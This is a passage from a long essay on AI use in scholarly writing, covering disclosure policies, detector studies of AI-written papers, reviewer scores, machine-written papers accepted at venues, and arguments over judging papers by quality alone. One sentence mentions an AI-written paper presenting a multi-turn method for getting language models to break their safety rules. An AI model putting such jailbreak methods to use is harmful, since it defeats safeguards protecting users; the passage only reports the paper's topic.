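In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required authors to disclose AI use. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing in the methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. By He and Bu's estimate, the number of papers with statistical traces of AI was by then roughly 40 times the number with a disclosure.

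That ratio does not mean that 39 out of 40 authors broke a rule. The method estimates AI use across a large group of papers and can't separate drafting from polishing, which many journals don't require authors to disclose. Some authors may also have disclosed their AI use in a cover letter or submission form, as a few journals ask. But *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done so but would be willing to.

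Disclosure is much more common at two large computer science conferences. In August 2026, Mohapatra and Pruthi reported on papers from ICLR 2026 and from EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. They tested a language model against human annotators, then used it to find and classify the disclosures.

| | He and Bu's journals | EMNLP 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 75,172 published articles from many fields | 3,216 accepted papers | 19,525 submissions |
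| Where disclosures counted | Methods and acknowledgements | Paper or submission checklist | Paper, ideally in a separate section |
| What counted | Help with writing | Any use of generative AI | Any use of generative AI |
| Share that disclosed | 0.1% | 40% | 64% |

Several differences probably contribute to the gap. The journal articles go back to early 2023, when few authors used these tools or knew the rules, and publication can take months. Computer scientists adopted AI early and are relatively open about using it. The conferences also gave authors an obvious place to report AI use, and ICLR had warned that it might reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. Most importantly, the conference figures include much copy-editing, which many journals would not have asked about. Of the ICLR papers with a disclosure, 96.5% mentioned editing. Nobody knows how many papers without a disclosure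 used AI, so neither conference's rate measures compliance.

Most statements also did not accept responsibility for the result, although 71% of survey participants expected authors to do so. Only 2% of the EMNLP statements and 23% of the ICLR statements did. Many authors may have thought it was obvious. One of the more complete statements, which did accept full responsibility, appeared word for word in 95 different ICLR submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspected that these papers shared authors, but the papers did not, and a detector rated the statement as AI-generated. Readers can learn very little from such a widely reused statement about how any one of the papers was written.

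### Does disclosure harm authors?

Authors who disclose AI use often fear that people will think less of their work, and an early experiment gives them some reason to. Niszczota and Conway (2023), as described by Mirończuk, asked 402 members of the US public about a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate, lower-quality work. But they weren't told how the researcher had checked the output, and experts might have reacted differently. Similarly, Reif and colleagues, cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, found that people consider employees who get help from AI less competent and motivated than those who get help from coworkers.

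The early study that did involve reviewers, *The Great AI Witch Hunt* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), showed 17 experienced conference reviewers six short texts each, drawn from original abstracts, AI paraphrases and AI-generated versions. The reviewers struggled to tell these apart, and the kind of text made little difference to how they judged the research. The study did not test how disclosing AI use affects reviewers' judgements, and 17 people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

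A newer experiment suggests that disclosure can help as well as harm. In work presented in 2026 and summarised by Mohapatra and Pruthi, Akpinar and colleagues had people read research abstracts with labels describing how much a person and a model had contributed. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and those written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. Without a label, readers speculated about where the text came from, while disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Disclosure may therefore help authors who had AI polish their English, but it would put those who had AI draft the whole paper in the group with the lowest ratings.

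These experiments leave uncertain how much disclosure would hurt an author in real peer review. Niszczota and Conway's participants were not reviewers, and Hadan and colleagues did not test disclosure. A conference could measure the effect directly by randomly showing or hiding the same authors' disclosure statements and comparing the scores.

Anecdotes suggest that some readers react strongly to the label itself. David Crotty, writing for The Scholarly Kitchen in August 2026, recalls that the blog once published an interview with an image labelled as AI-generated. Readers were furious about the image and ignored the interview. Crotty thinks most would not have thought twice about the image without the label. The blog's editors now receive several emails a day accusing posts of being AI-written, including some to which Crotty had added text himself. These complaints come from people angry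 enough to write in, so they don't show how a typical reviewer would react, but authors may well have such readers in mind when they decide what to disclose.

### Why it can pay to say nothing

Even a small penalty for disclosure can give authors a reason to hide AI drafting. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and admitting AI drafting would reduce this to 27%. If the conference rejects any paper it catches with undisclosed drafting, an author who cares only about acceptance does better by staying silent unless the conference catches more than one in ten such papers. The real figures are unknown, but catching one in ten may be hard. Crotty reports that even the best detectors may give the same label to text that AI wrote and text that it only translated or polished, so a positive result does not show that the author hid any drafting.

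A ban on submissions would make concealment riskier, but it would also frighten honest authors who are unsure whether their use of AI counts. Some authors also fail to disclose without meaning to deceive. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which some did not disclose because they considered their use appropriate or thought everyone used AI now.

This incentive undermines the purpose of the rule. Careful authors who follow it attract extra scrutiny and perhaps some prejudice, while authors who never read their own paper can omit the disclosure or copy a reassuring one. Jung's reviewer would then look hardest at the papers with candid disclosures. A paper without a disclosure could be entirely human-written or entirely machine-written. The burden may also fall more heavily on non-native English speakers. Hosseini and colleagues warn that disclosing help with English can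 reveal their background and expose them to the bias AI was supposed to help them avoid.

Venues could make disclosure less risky for authors. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals do not say how they evaluate disclosures, so authors must guess whether one will count against them. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of journal editors in health professions education, recommends that editors say more openly that they don't want to punish people for disclosing. Structured forms might also help. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had 31 academics write a disclosure with and without one. With the form, they wrote more complete statements and felt no less comfortable about them, though they weren't awaiting a reviewer's decision at the time.

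A more direct solution is to hide the disclosure until the decision has been made. Hosseini and colleagues propose optional checkboxes that become visible only after publication. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell editors everything, but tell readers only as much as the risk to the science warrants. Hiding the statement from reviewers protects authors from prejudice, but it also removes the help that Jung wanted. The sensible compromise is to tell reviewers when AI produced proofs, code or analysis, so they know what to check, and to disclose help with the prose only after acceptance. Drafting can introduce errors too, but reviewers can check the text against the results.

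### What the ACM decided

The ACM has now gone further and no longer asks authors to disclose AI use in writing. Its *Policy on Authorship* (2023) had exempted little more than spelling, grammar and translation tools from disclosure, and advised anyone in doubt to "err on the side of caution" and disclose. The ACM promised to update the policy as the difference between generative AI and ordinary word processors became less clear.

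On 17 March 2026, Jonathan Aldrich wrote in Balzer's thread that the ACM's Publications Board had discussed its disclosure rule that day. AI use was becoming ubiquitous across the ACM's publications and was "largely undisclosed", and the board was debating whether there was still any point in requiring disclosure. The committee that investigates ethics and plagiarism cases was already spending a large and growing amount of time on them. Aldrich had the impression that its members would rather spend that time on threats to the integrity of research than on otherwise harmless omissions. He added that, whatever the board decided, authors would remain fully responsible and could never use hallucination as an excuse.

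The ACM changed the policy in May. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new version. Authors no longer have to disclose AI help with writing. If they use AI in the research itself, including for code, data, analysis or figures that bear on the conclusions, they must describe that use in detail in the methods section. All named authors are accountable for any problematic content, wherever it came from.

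Under this policy, Fonseca's hypothetical paper would have to report that a model generated the code and analysed the experiments, but not that a model wrote the manuscript. This is reasonable, because the ACM still asks for the information readers need to evaluate the results and no longer has to investigate who wrote the sentences of a sound paper. Reviewers lose any chance of being warned about fluent nonsense like the papers Balzer received, but people who submit such papers were the least likely to give a useful warning.

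Others have kept disclosure or made it stricter. FAccT is an ACM conference, but it bans AI-generated text, citing its own values, and requires every paper to include a statement about generative AI, even if the authors used none. It says the statement will help reviewers evaluate the authors' contributions. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network kept its disclosure requirements when it revised its guidance. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), a global consultation supported by publishers and COPE is trying to agree on a common standard. Papers for its second round, published by the International Science Council (2026), still list as open questions which uses authors should disclose and how they should signal responsibility.

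Until venues agree on a rule, authors who stand behind an AI-drafted text have to follow the rule of the venue they submit it to. If the venue asks about drafting, they have to answer truthfully, even if they think the question is pointless. If it doesn't ask, and AI only wrote up work that they have checked and understand, readers lose little useful information when the paper doesn't mention it.

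## Are AI-written papers worse, and does origin predict quality?

A reviewer who isn't told whether AI wrote a paper must judge it by its text, and good prose used to be a useful clue to its quality. The largest study of whether it still is, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

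To find AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the words in the originals and the rewrites, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

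More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found this reversal on all three servers and again in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. They also found it for promotional language. They conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research.

Among AI-assisted papers, those with elaborate prose did worse than those with plain prose, but this does not mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. Perhaps prose becomes plainer when authors rework what the model writes. Elaborate prose would then mainly be a sign that the text had been lightly edited. That would fit the randomised trial on abstracts, in which reviewers' decisions depended mainly on how much the authors had edited.

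The same study reported that after authors began using AI, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected to the study's use of the first month in which the detector flagged one of an author's abstracts as the date that author began using AI. An author who posts five papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged than an author who posts one, so the first flagged month tends to be busy and the month before it quiet. When Renault and colleagues flagged papers at random, output still appeared to rise by nearly as much.

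Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied with comparisons that avoid the problem. In one, authors whose first detected AI use was in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no increase. They do not claim that AI caused the rise. The dispute does not affect their finding about prose.

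### How much do models write?

Estimates of how many papers contain AI text range from a few percent to nearly 90%, largely because they count different things. Some studies look for any trace of AI in a paper's vocabulary. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) counted 38 words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore", in the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers. Its estimate for 2025 ranged from 36% to about 80%, depending on assumptions about how common these words would have been if nobody used AI, which can't be observed. It also cites a study that found excess AI vocabulary in 89% of biomedical papers by late 2025.

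Signs of AI use in a paper are weak evidence that AI drafted it. Saad and Ting calibrated their method on 392 papers whose authors said they had used a model, almost all of them for grammar, clarity or language editing.

Other studies use detectors that classify whole passages. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* applied Pangram to computer science papers on arXiv, separating reviews of earlier work from other papers. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported on the roughly 19,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. NeurIPS (2026) screened its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covered 7,251 medical articles.

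| Papers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 2025 (Saad and Ting) | Any trace of AI vocabulary | 54% |
| Computer science reviews on arXiv, 2025 (*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*) | Pangram classed the paper as AI | 43.3%, up from 7.4% in 2023 |
| Other computer science papers on arXiv, 2025 (same source) | Pangram classed the paper as AI | 23.3%, up from 2.7% in 2023 |
| ICLR 2026 submissions (Emi) | More than half of the text was AI-generated | 9% |
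| NeurIPS 2026 position papers (NeurIPS) | Pangram flagged every passage | 28.2%, up from 8.2% in 2025 |
| Medical articles since 2022 (*Rising Prevalence*) | The article contained AI-generated text | 2.7% |

Position papers may attract AI drafting because a model can write one without running an experiment. But the rise also occurred in the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, where the share of papers with at least half their passages flagged went from 5.6% to 43.7% in a year.

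Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted submissions to arXiv instead of using AI detectors. Between 2022 and late 2025, while researchers were taking up chatbots for writing, submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year, about as fast as before. Growth then jumped early in 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work through long tasks alone. Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of this growth came from a larger number of authors, and single-author papers rose from 29% to 37% of the total. Experimental particle physics, where large teams report measurements, did not shift towards single authors.

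The timing suggests that AI now does more of the research in these papers as well as the writing. Contaldi could not identify which papers used AI or tell whether the extra papers were good.

### Reviewers' scores

Studies that compare quality mostly find that papers with more AI text fare worse. Emi (2024), in *AI Conference Papers are Increasingly Being Written by AI*, reports that Pangram flagged the abstracts of 5.42% of the papers ICLR rejected in 2024, compared with 1.4% to 2.7% of those it accepted, depending on how prominently the conference featured them. For ICLR 2026, Emi analysed full papers and found that average review scores fell as the share of AI text rose. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, fully AI-generated papers scored about a point lower than fully human-written ones in AI-written reviews. Emi's sample probably understates the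 problem a little, because ICLR had already removed some fully AI-generated papers.

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) found the same pattern in NeurIPS and ICLR abstracts with a different detector. AI reviewers on *AiraXiv* (2026), a platform open to human and AI scientists, also gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human-written ones. This was true both among papers that human experts had accepted and among those they had rejected.

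The most detailed comparison comes from an ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The workshop received 801 submissions, up from 320 at the previous one seven months earlier. Its chairs, all specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They ran every paper through Pangram, which divides a text into passages and flags those that look AI-generated. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop selected as its best, had under a quarter of their passages flagged. Heavily flagged papers were more common among the other accepted papers, and most common among the rejected ones.

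The desk-rejected papers were also heavily AI-written, partly because of how the chairs found them. The chairs used Pangram and a reference checker to choose which papers to inspect by hand, then desk-rejected 59 that had incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously false references. An equally incomprehensible abstract written by a person might have gone through to reviewers. This selection method cannot explain the difference between spotlight papers and those that reviewers later rejected.

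Some of the reviewers were probably using AI too, and it affected their scores. Heavily AI-written papers averaged 3.82 from reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 3.08 from those it classed as human. In 24 cases the same paper had both kinds of review, and the AI-generated ones scored it 1.38 points higher on average. AI-generated reviews at ICLR gave papers higher scores in general, so the workshop's result doesn't necessarily mean that models prefer AI writing. But including these reviews in the averages may hide some of what human experts thought of the papers.

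These differences are real but too small to predict whether a single paper will be accepted. Suppose a conference accepts 30% of its submissions and flags abstracts as AI-written at the rates Emi found in 2024. It would accept about one in six of the papers with flagged abstracts and three in ten of the others. Reviewers would reject most papers in both groups, and anyone who rejected every flagged paper unread would turn away some good ones.

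### What the comparisons leave out

None of these studies separates careful authors from careless ones, and that matters more than any problem with the detectors. Suppose careful authors get 30% of their papers accepted and careless authors 10%, whether or not they use AI to draft. If careless authors write 80% of the AI-drafted papers and 20% of the rest, 14% of AI-drafted papers will be accepted, compared with 26% of the others. AI drafting would then predict rejection even though it hadn't made any paper worse.

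Weaker or hurried authors may well use AI more, since people who want to put in the least effort have the most to gain from it. At the workshop, single-author papers made up 24% of submissions in 2026, up from 9% in 2024, and tended to contain more AI text than the others. A single author has no one to notice a bad experiment, so working alone could explain some of the lower quality of papers with more AI text.

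Detectors measure wording, so they can't tell whether an author has checked an AI draft. A paper whose author spent a month checking the draft can read just like one whose author never read it. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track concede that authors who use AI extensively but believe they use it responsibly are "often indistinguishable" from those who break the rules. Detectors can also miss AI's role in the research. If a researcher has an agent run all the experiments and then describes them in their own words, a detector will classify the paper as human-written.

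Reviewers' scores are an imperfect measure of quality for a similar reason. Reviewers who recognise AI prose may trust the work less or dislike reading it, and so give a sound paper a lower score. This reaction could explain part of the link between AI text and low scores.

Some careful authors do use AI heavily, as Contaldi did in a study of arXiv. A Claude model gathered the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, while Contaldi gave it about 60 instructions and replies. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Contaldi discloses all this in the paper, reviewed the analysis and accepts responsibility for the content. The paper is close to case 1, although AI did much of the research too. Any of the studies above would have counted it with the other AI-written papers.

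Conferences already have some of the data a better study would need. ICLR's reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, and *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) analyses 150,634 of their reviews. It suggests combining such scores with a measure of AI writing in each paper and an independent assessment of its contribution. That could show whether AI-drafted papers are badly presented or contribute little. ICLR also asks authors, in its model statement on AI use, to describe how they checked the work. Studying papers whose authors describe thorough checks would come closer to isolating AI-written papers that their authors fully understand, though some authors would exaggerate.

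For now, the evidence supports treating AI drafting as a mild warning sign in a large pool of submissions, but it is almost no help in judging papers whose authors checked and understood everything. The sign will probably also become less useful as more people draft with AI. Careless authors could make up much of the group when it was small, but a group that includes most authors will look much like authors in general.

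### Machine-written papers that passed review

A few papers produced almost entirely by AI have satisfied human reviewers. The best-documented case is The AI Scientist, an automated system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the cooperation of the conference and the workshop's organisers. Reviewers who did not know who had written the papers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the acceptance threshold.

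The accepted paper described unexpected obstacles to a method for helping neural networks generalise. This suited the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomed negative results. The two rejected papers were on mislabelled training data and on detecting agricultural pests. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reprints both with the developers' criticisms. A workshop has a lower bar than the main conference, and none of the three papers met the conference's standard.

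Nobody edited the manuscripts, but The Point reports that humans helped pick the system's most promising outputs. The acceptance rate of one in three therefore applies only to a selected batch, and the rate for everything the system wrote would presumably be lower.

A few months later, Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard when ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper "Tempest" for the main proceedings in 2025 (Intology, *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*). The paper presents a way of getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. An ICLR workshop had already accepted a preliminary version. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about one in five. According to Intology, people helped only with the manuscript, mainly by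 making figures, formatting citations and fixing small errors. One acceptance shows that such a system can meet the conference's standard, but not how often it does.

By 2026, it was no longer remarkable for an AI system to produce a complete paper. Krammer (2026), in *What Does It Mean Now That AI Is Creating Academic Papers?*, reports that the automated system FARS completed 166 machine learning papers in about 417 hours, at around $1,100 each. These figures measure output and don't show how reviewers would have received the papers. Krammer also describes Google's PaperOrchestra, which turns a researcher's experimental logs and rough notes into a manuscript with figures and verified citations. This is closer to AI drafting as most researchers would use it. In blind evaluations, 11 AI researchers clearly preferred its papers to those of other autonomous systems. Because this comparison was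 between AI systems, it doesn't show how well PaperOrchestra writes compared with a person.

The strongest machine-produced research of 2026 was in mathematics, and it didn't need conference reviewers to confirm that it was right. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had sought for over 150 years. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a long-standing Erdős conjecture, and mathematicians verified and praised the result. Terence Tao has said that he enjoys reading some AI-generated proofs and learns from them. Machine origin therefore doesn't limit how good research can be. The same kind of software can also produce meaningless papers like Balzer's submissions, and the difference in quality depends on how well people or programs choose and check the output.

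### Knowing where to look for errors

Even if a paper's origin does little to predict its quality, it may help predict what kind of errors the paper has. In Balzer's thread, Ralf Jung argued for disclosure on the grounds that models and people tend to fail differently. Models learn to generate plausible text, so a typical failure is an argument that looks right but is entirely wrong. Jung accepted that people could write such arguments before, but thought language models had automated the process and vastly increased its scale.

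When people write a long proof by cases and cannot make one case work, the writing often shows it. The prose becomes vague, or they write that the remaining cases are similar, and an experienced reviewer checks that point first. A model may write out the false case in the same confident detail as the true ones. A reviewer who knows this will work through the cases the theorem depends on most instead of looking for awkward writing. Kusumegi and colleagues found much the same problem in whole papers, where polished prose had stopped being a sign of good work.

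Jung gave no figures, and the typical errors will change as models improve. Advice based on papers from 2024 could have reviewers looking for the wrong errors in 2027. Authors who check their drafts thoroughly will also have removed many of the errors Jung had in mind, though reviewers cannot tell which authors have done so.

Using origin in this way is different from using it to decide the outcome. In 2026, ICLR told its area chairs which submissions contained a high proportion of AI-generated text. It desk-rejected papers with hallucinated references, after at least three people had looked at each case, but did not reject papers for AI-generated text alone. Similarly, the interpretability workshop's chairs read the flagged papers before rejecting any. The NeurIPS position paper track, by contrast, had required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, and it desk-rejected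 178 submissions mainly because Pangram's scores indicated that their authors had not.

Checking AI-drafted papers more closely does affect who gets rejected. Suppose reviewers normally catch a certain kind of error half the time, but 80% of the time when they are looking for it. If they looked for it only in AI-drafted papers, they would reject 80 out of 100 AI-drafted papers with the error, but only 50 out of 100 human-written ones. Authors whose AI-drafted papers were rejected could fairly complain that other papers with the same error got through, but their own papers would still be flawed. If reviewers are competent, a careful author in case 1 risks little more than some extra questions, whereas a rule that rejects papers for their origin would reject that author's paper too.

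A check that is easy enough to run on every paper avoids the unfairness. For example, software can look for nonexistent references without knowing whether AI wrote the text. Origin is most useful for deciding which papers should get an expert's time.

Jung and Fonseca both recognised that machine-checked proofs reduce the need for it further. If Lean or Rocq accepts a proof, reviewers don't need to look for bad steps, whether a person or a model wrote them. This could help most in mathematics, where submissions have grown fastest.

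But somebody still has to read the definitions, as experts did for the Riemann hypothesis, and a paper on programming languages usually introduces its own. For example, a paper might present a new type system (a set of rules for rejecting faulty programs before they run) and prove that every program the rules accept will run safely. If a mistake makes the rules reject every program, the theorem is still true and a proof checker will confirm it, but the type system is useless. A reviewer of an AI-drafted paper with a verified proof should therefore spend less time on the proof and more on the rules, on whether they accept any interesting programs, and on any experiments, which the proof checker never examined.

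## Should quality alone decide what happens to a paper?

Reviewers can use a paper's origin to decide where to look for errors and still ignore it when they reach a verdict. Klaus Ostermann thought they should ignore it because, in his view, only a paper's excellence matters.

### The case for yes

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that philosophy journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy, so if an AI can write an excellent paper, journals should "strongly consider" publishing it. They define excellent papers as original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful, and they want editors to judge submissions primarily on those qualities, not on authorship. They would still let some journals refuse work by AI, just as some publish only work by undergraduates.

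Eva and colleagues imagine a philosopher called Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened, and the editors and reviewers unanimously accept it before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to think the journal should publish the paper. They would say the same if Bob had thrown his laptop down the stairs and found the paper on the screen afterwards.

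Bob is honest, so nobody can object that he hid anything, but nothing in the story suggests that he could defend his paper. If only quality counts, a journal should accept a sound paper that its authors don't understand (case 3) as readily as one that they do (case 1). Anyone who wants authors to understand their work needs a reason besides quality, for example that reviewers depend on authors to answer questions. Eva and colleagues also assume that the paper is original and set aside whether models plagiarise. Real reviewers can't assume this, because even experts can mistake a copied method for a new one, as those who missed the source of the "resonance graph" did.

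Peter Singer, a philosopher who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, reached a similar view in a November 2026 essay, reposted by Your Democracy as *why reject the best?*. He sees no reason to reject an AI-generated article if the best available reviewers agree that it advances our understanding. Under his proposal, contributors would state whether they were the author, a co-author, a prompter or merely a "corresponding agent", who submitted the article and dealt with the editors. The journal would compare that statement with a detector's estimate and publish both. Singer was speaking for himself, not his journal. Savulescu and Schuklenk, in *Forget Plagiarism*, likewise hold that originality, utility and contribution are what now matter in academic work.

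In July 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an AI-written paper by Simon Goldstein. According to Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, Claude wrote all of it. The paper names Claude as part of its method and includes a report on how Goldstein worked with it. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that the journal published the paper to start a debate about the nature of scholarship, so it wasn't judged on quality alone, and its origin may have counted in its favour.

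Kevin Munger, a journal editor, applies the principle to bad papers instead. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), he describes being asked three times in two months to review papers that he was sure were largely AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. The editors would not act on his complaints, and some said their publishers had forbidden them to enforce the rule. Munger wants editors to use the discretion they already have to desk-reject such papers because they are bad, without mentioning AI, so that nobody has to prove that AI wrote them. He still thinks origin is relevant, and suggests running every article through the AI detector Pangram and letting editors and reviewers decide what to do with the score.

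### Two proposals for journals

Eva and colleagues' own proposal, the Sponsorship Model, asks for more than quality. At least one person has to vouch for every AI-generated paper. In their example, two logicians have an AI survey the literature on a neglected problem, check the manuscript and its citations as they would check their own, and submit it openly as an AI paper. If something in it turns out to be wrong, the journal can hold them responsible. Journals would also limit the number of these papers, for instance by:

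- reviewing only a certain number each year;
- letting each philosopher sponsor one a year;
- requiring at least three sponsors per paper;
- barring sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year.

All of these limits depend on knowing that AI wrote the paper. A philosopher who has used up this year's sponsorship could submit the next AI paper as their own work, and would be better off than an honest colleague who waited. Eva and colleagues mention that journals commonly consider only one paper per person at a time. That rule applies however a paper was written, so it gives authors no reason to lie about using AI.

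An AI philosophy competition already uses a weaker kind of sponsorship. Its rules, quoted in Weinberg's *A Request from an AI* (2026), require every entry to have a human custodian who gives a real name and email address. The custodian can handle correspondence without counting as the author, whereas Eva and colleagues' sponsor must answer for the argument.

In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) argue that publication has always certified both that a claim holds up and that a person contributed enough to deserve credit for it. Reviewers never had to separate the two when people wrote everything. Now that an automated system can produce a valid paper, Lu and colleagues want reviewers to judge them separately.

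Reviewers would first assess the work by the usual standards, whatever its origin. They would then grade its contribution against what the best automated system could have produced at the time of submission. Category A is for work such a system could have done, which would presumably include a routine meta-analysis of diets for type 2 diabetes. Category B is for work that a person had to direct at identifiable stages. Category C is for work on problems that current systems could not even have formulated. To give reviewers a basis for comparison, each venue would run the best systems on agreed problems and publish the top results in reserved slots.

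Under this scheme, AI drafting would hardly affect a paper's grade. A researcher who had a new idea and let a model write it up could earn a C, while a team that spent months on the diabetes meta-analysis by hand might get an A, the lowest grade. This is a sensible way to value a contribution, though hard on the team. But reviewers would have to know what the best system could do on the day of submission, which changes every few months. The framework also gives every reviewer another judgement to make, and Lu and colleagues have tried it on only two representative cases.

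### Authors writing in a second language

Judging by quality also seems fairer to researchers whose first language isn't English. Suppose two chemists run equally good experiments, but only one writes English easily. If AI drafting counts against a paper, the other chemist is penalized for needing help with the language.

Philosophers argued about this in the comments on a July 2026 post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* A commenter called "a nonnative english speaker" said that using AI to correct grammar and make sentences more natural can leave prose looking AI-generated, even though AI did not write the paper. Another replied that the prose looks AI-generated because it is. Eli Alshanetsky thought a ban on AI text would have to rely on suspicion, since nobody can reliably verify who wrote what, and that readers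 would trust well-known authors and accuse unknown authors writing in a second language.

Alshanetsky also said that detectors are famously bad at telling AI text from non-native English. Newer evidence on Pangram is more reassuring. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* describes a check of 25 stories that had won the Caine Prize for African Writing, all of which Pangram classed as fully human. In another check, Pangram found at least 1% AI text in only one of 187 books by African authors. But professional novelists are not much like scientists who struggle with English. And even an accurate detector doesn't help authors who used AI to fix their English, because it will correctly flag the AI's sentences.

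Judging by quality is fair to these authors only if quality means the quality of the research. Munger wants editors to desk-reject papers whose prose falls below academic standards. That would also reject a good experiment described in clumsy English and give its author good reason to use AI next time. A fair editor should ask whether the paper makes an intelligible claim and supports it before considering its style.

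### Does the same text mean the same thing?

Jeremy Gibbons objected to Ostermann's principle in Balzer's thread by recommending Borges's "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*". Borges's narrator compares identical sentences by Cervantes and Menard that call history the mother of truth. He reads the sentence as conventional praise of history from Cervantes, but as a startling philosophical claim from Menard, a twentieth-century writer. Gibbons thought research papers work similarly. "Science is not just the recording of bald facts," he wrote. "We are telling stories."

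He is right that readers use context to interpret a paper. "We were surprised by this result" is informative if specialists wrote it after ten years of getting a different result. If a model added the sentence because papers often contain one like it, readers learn nothing from it. But authors who check an AI draft can delete the sentence if they weren't surprised, and if they were, they can keep it and tell readers something true about themselves.

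The story is also an odd choice for an argument against AI text, because the narrator finds Menard's version far richer than the original. A different origin can change what a text means without making it worse. Conferences with anonymous review already hide much of the context Gibbons has in mind, since reviewers don't know whether a paper comes from a famous laboratory or a first-year student. Reviewers can still tell from the text which earlier work it responds to, which is enough for most verdicts.

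In *Why Scientific Papers Should Still Be Written by Humans* (tsp, 2026), Thomas Spielauer, who blogs as tsp, objects to AI-written papers because of their effect on the literature as a whole. Spielauer accepts that AI can produce correct scientific prose, but argues that papers also record how different people understand a subject, through what they emphasise, which analogies they choose and how cautiously they state their conclusions. If everyone passes their papers through the same few models, these differences shrink. Later models then learn from those papers, which shrinks the differences further.

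Spielauer describes this feedback with a simple formula. If *a* is the share of papers that models have influenced, the next generation of training text is a mixture:

next mixture = (1 − *a*) × human writing + *a* × the current model's writing

Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose 10% of researchers would explain a topic in some unusual way, and each model does so half as often as the papers it learned from. If half of all papers are written with models, the unusual explanation falls from 10% of papers to 7.5% in the first round and eventually settles a little below 7%. If nine in ten papers are written with models, it falls to 5.5% and then eventually to about 2%. The result depends heavily on how many people still write for themselves. Spielauer therefore thinks the argument gets stronger as AI improves, because nearly everyone will be tempted to use a good writing assistant.

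This is a good reason to want plenty of human-written papers, but a poor reason to reject any particular AI-drafted one. A journal that rejected a sound experiment because AI drafted the paper would lose the finding and preserve only a tiny part of the record. Journals that publish only human writing, which Eva and colleagues would allow, could maintain the record. Disclosure would also help, because historians and model developers could leave AI-drafted papers out of their samples. The ACM gave up some of that benefit when it stopped asking authors whether AI had helped with the writing.

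Spielauer would let AI check calculations, find sources and criticise a draft, as long as a person does the rewriting. He distinguishes pointing out an ambiguous pronoun from supplying a better paragraph. This rule would suit the fluent chemist better than the one who needs AI to supply the paragraph.

### What readers cannot see on the page

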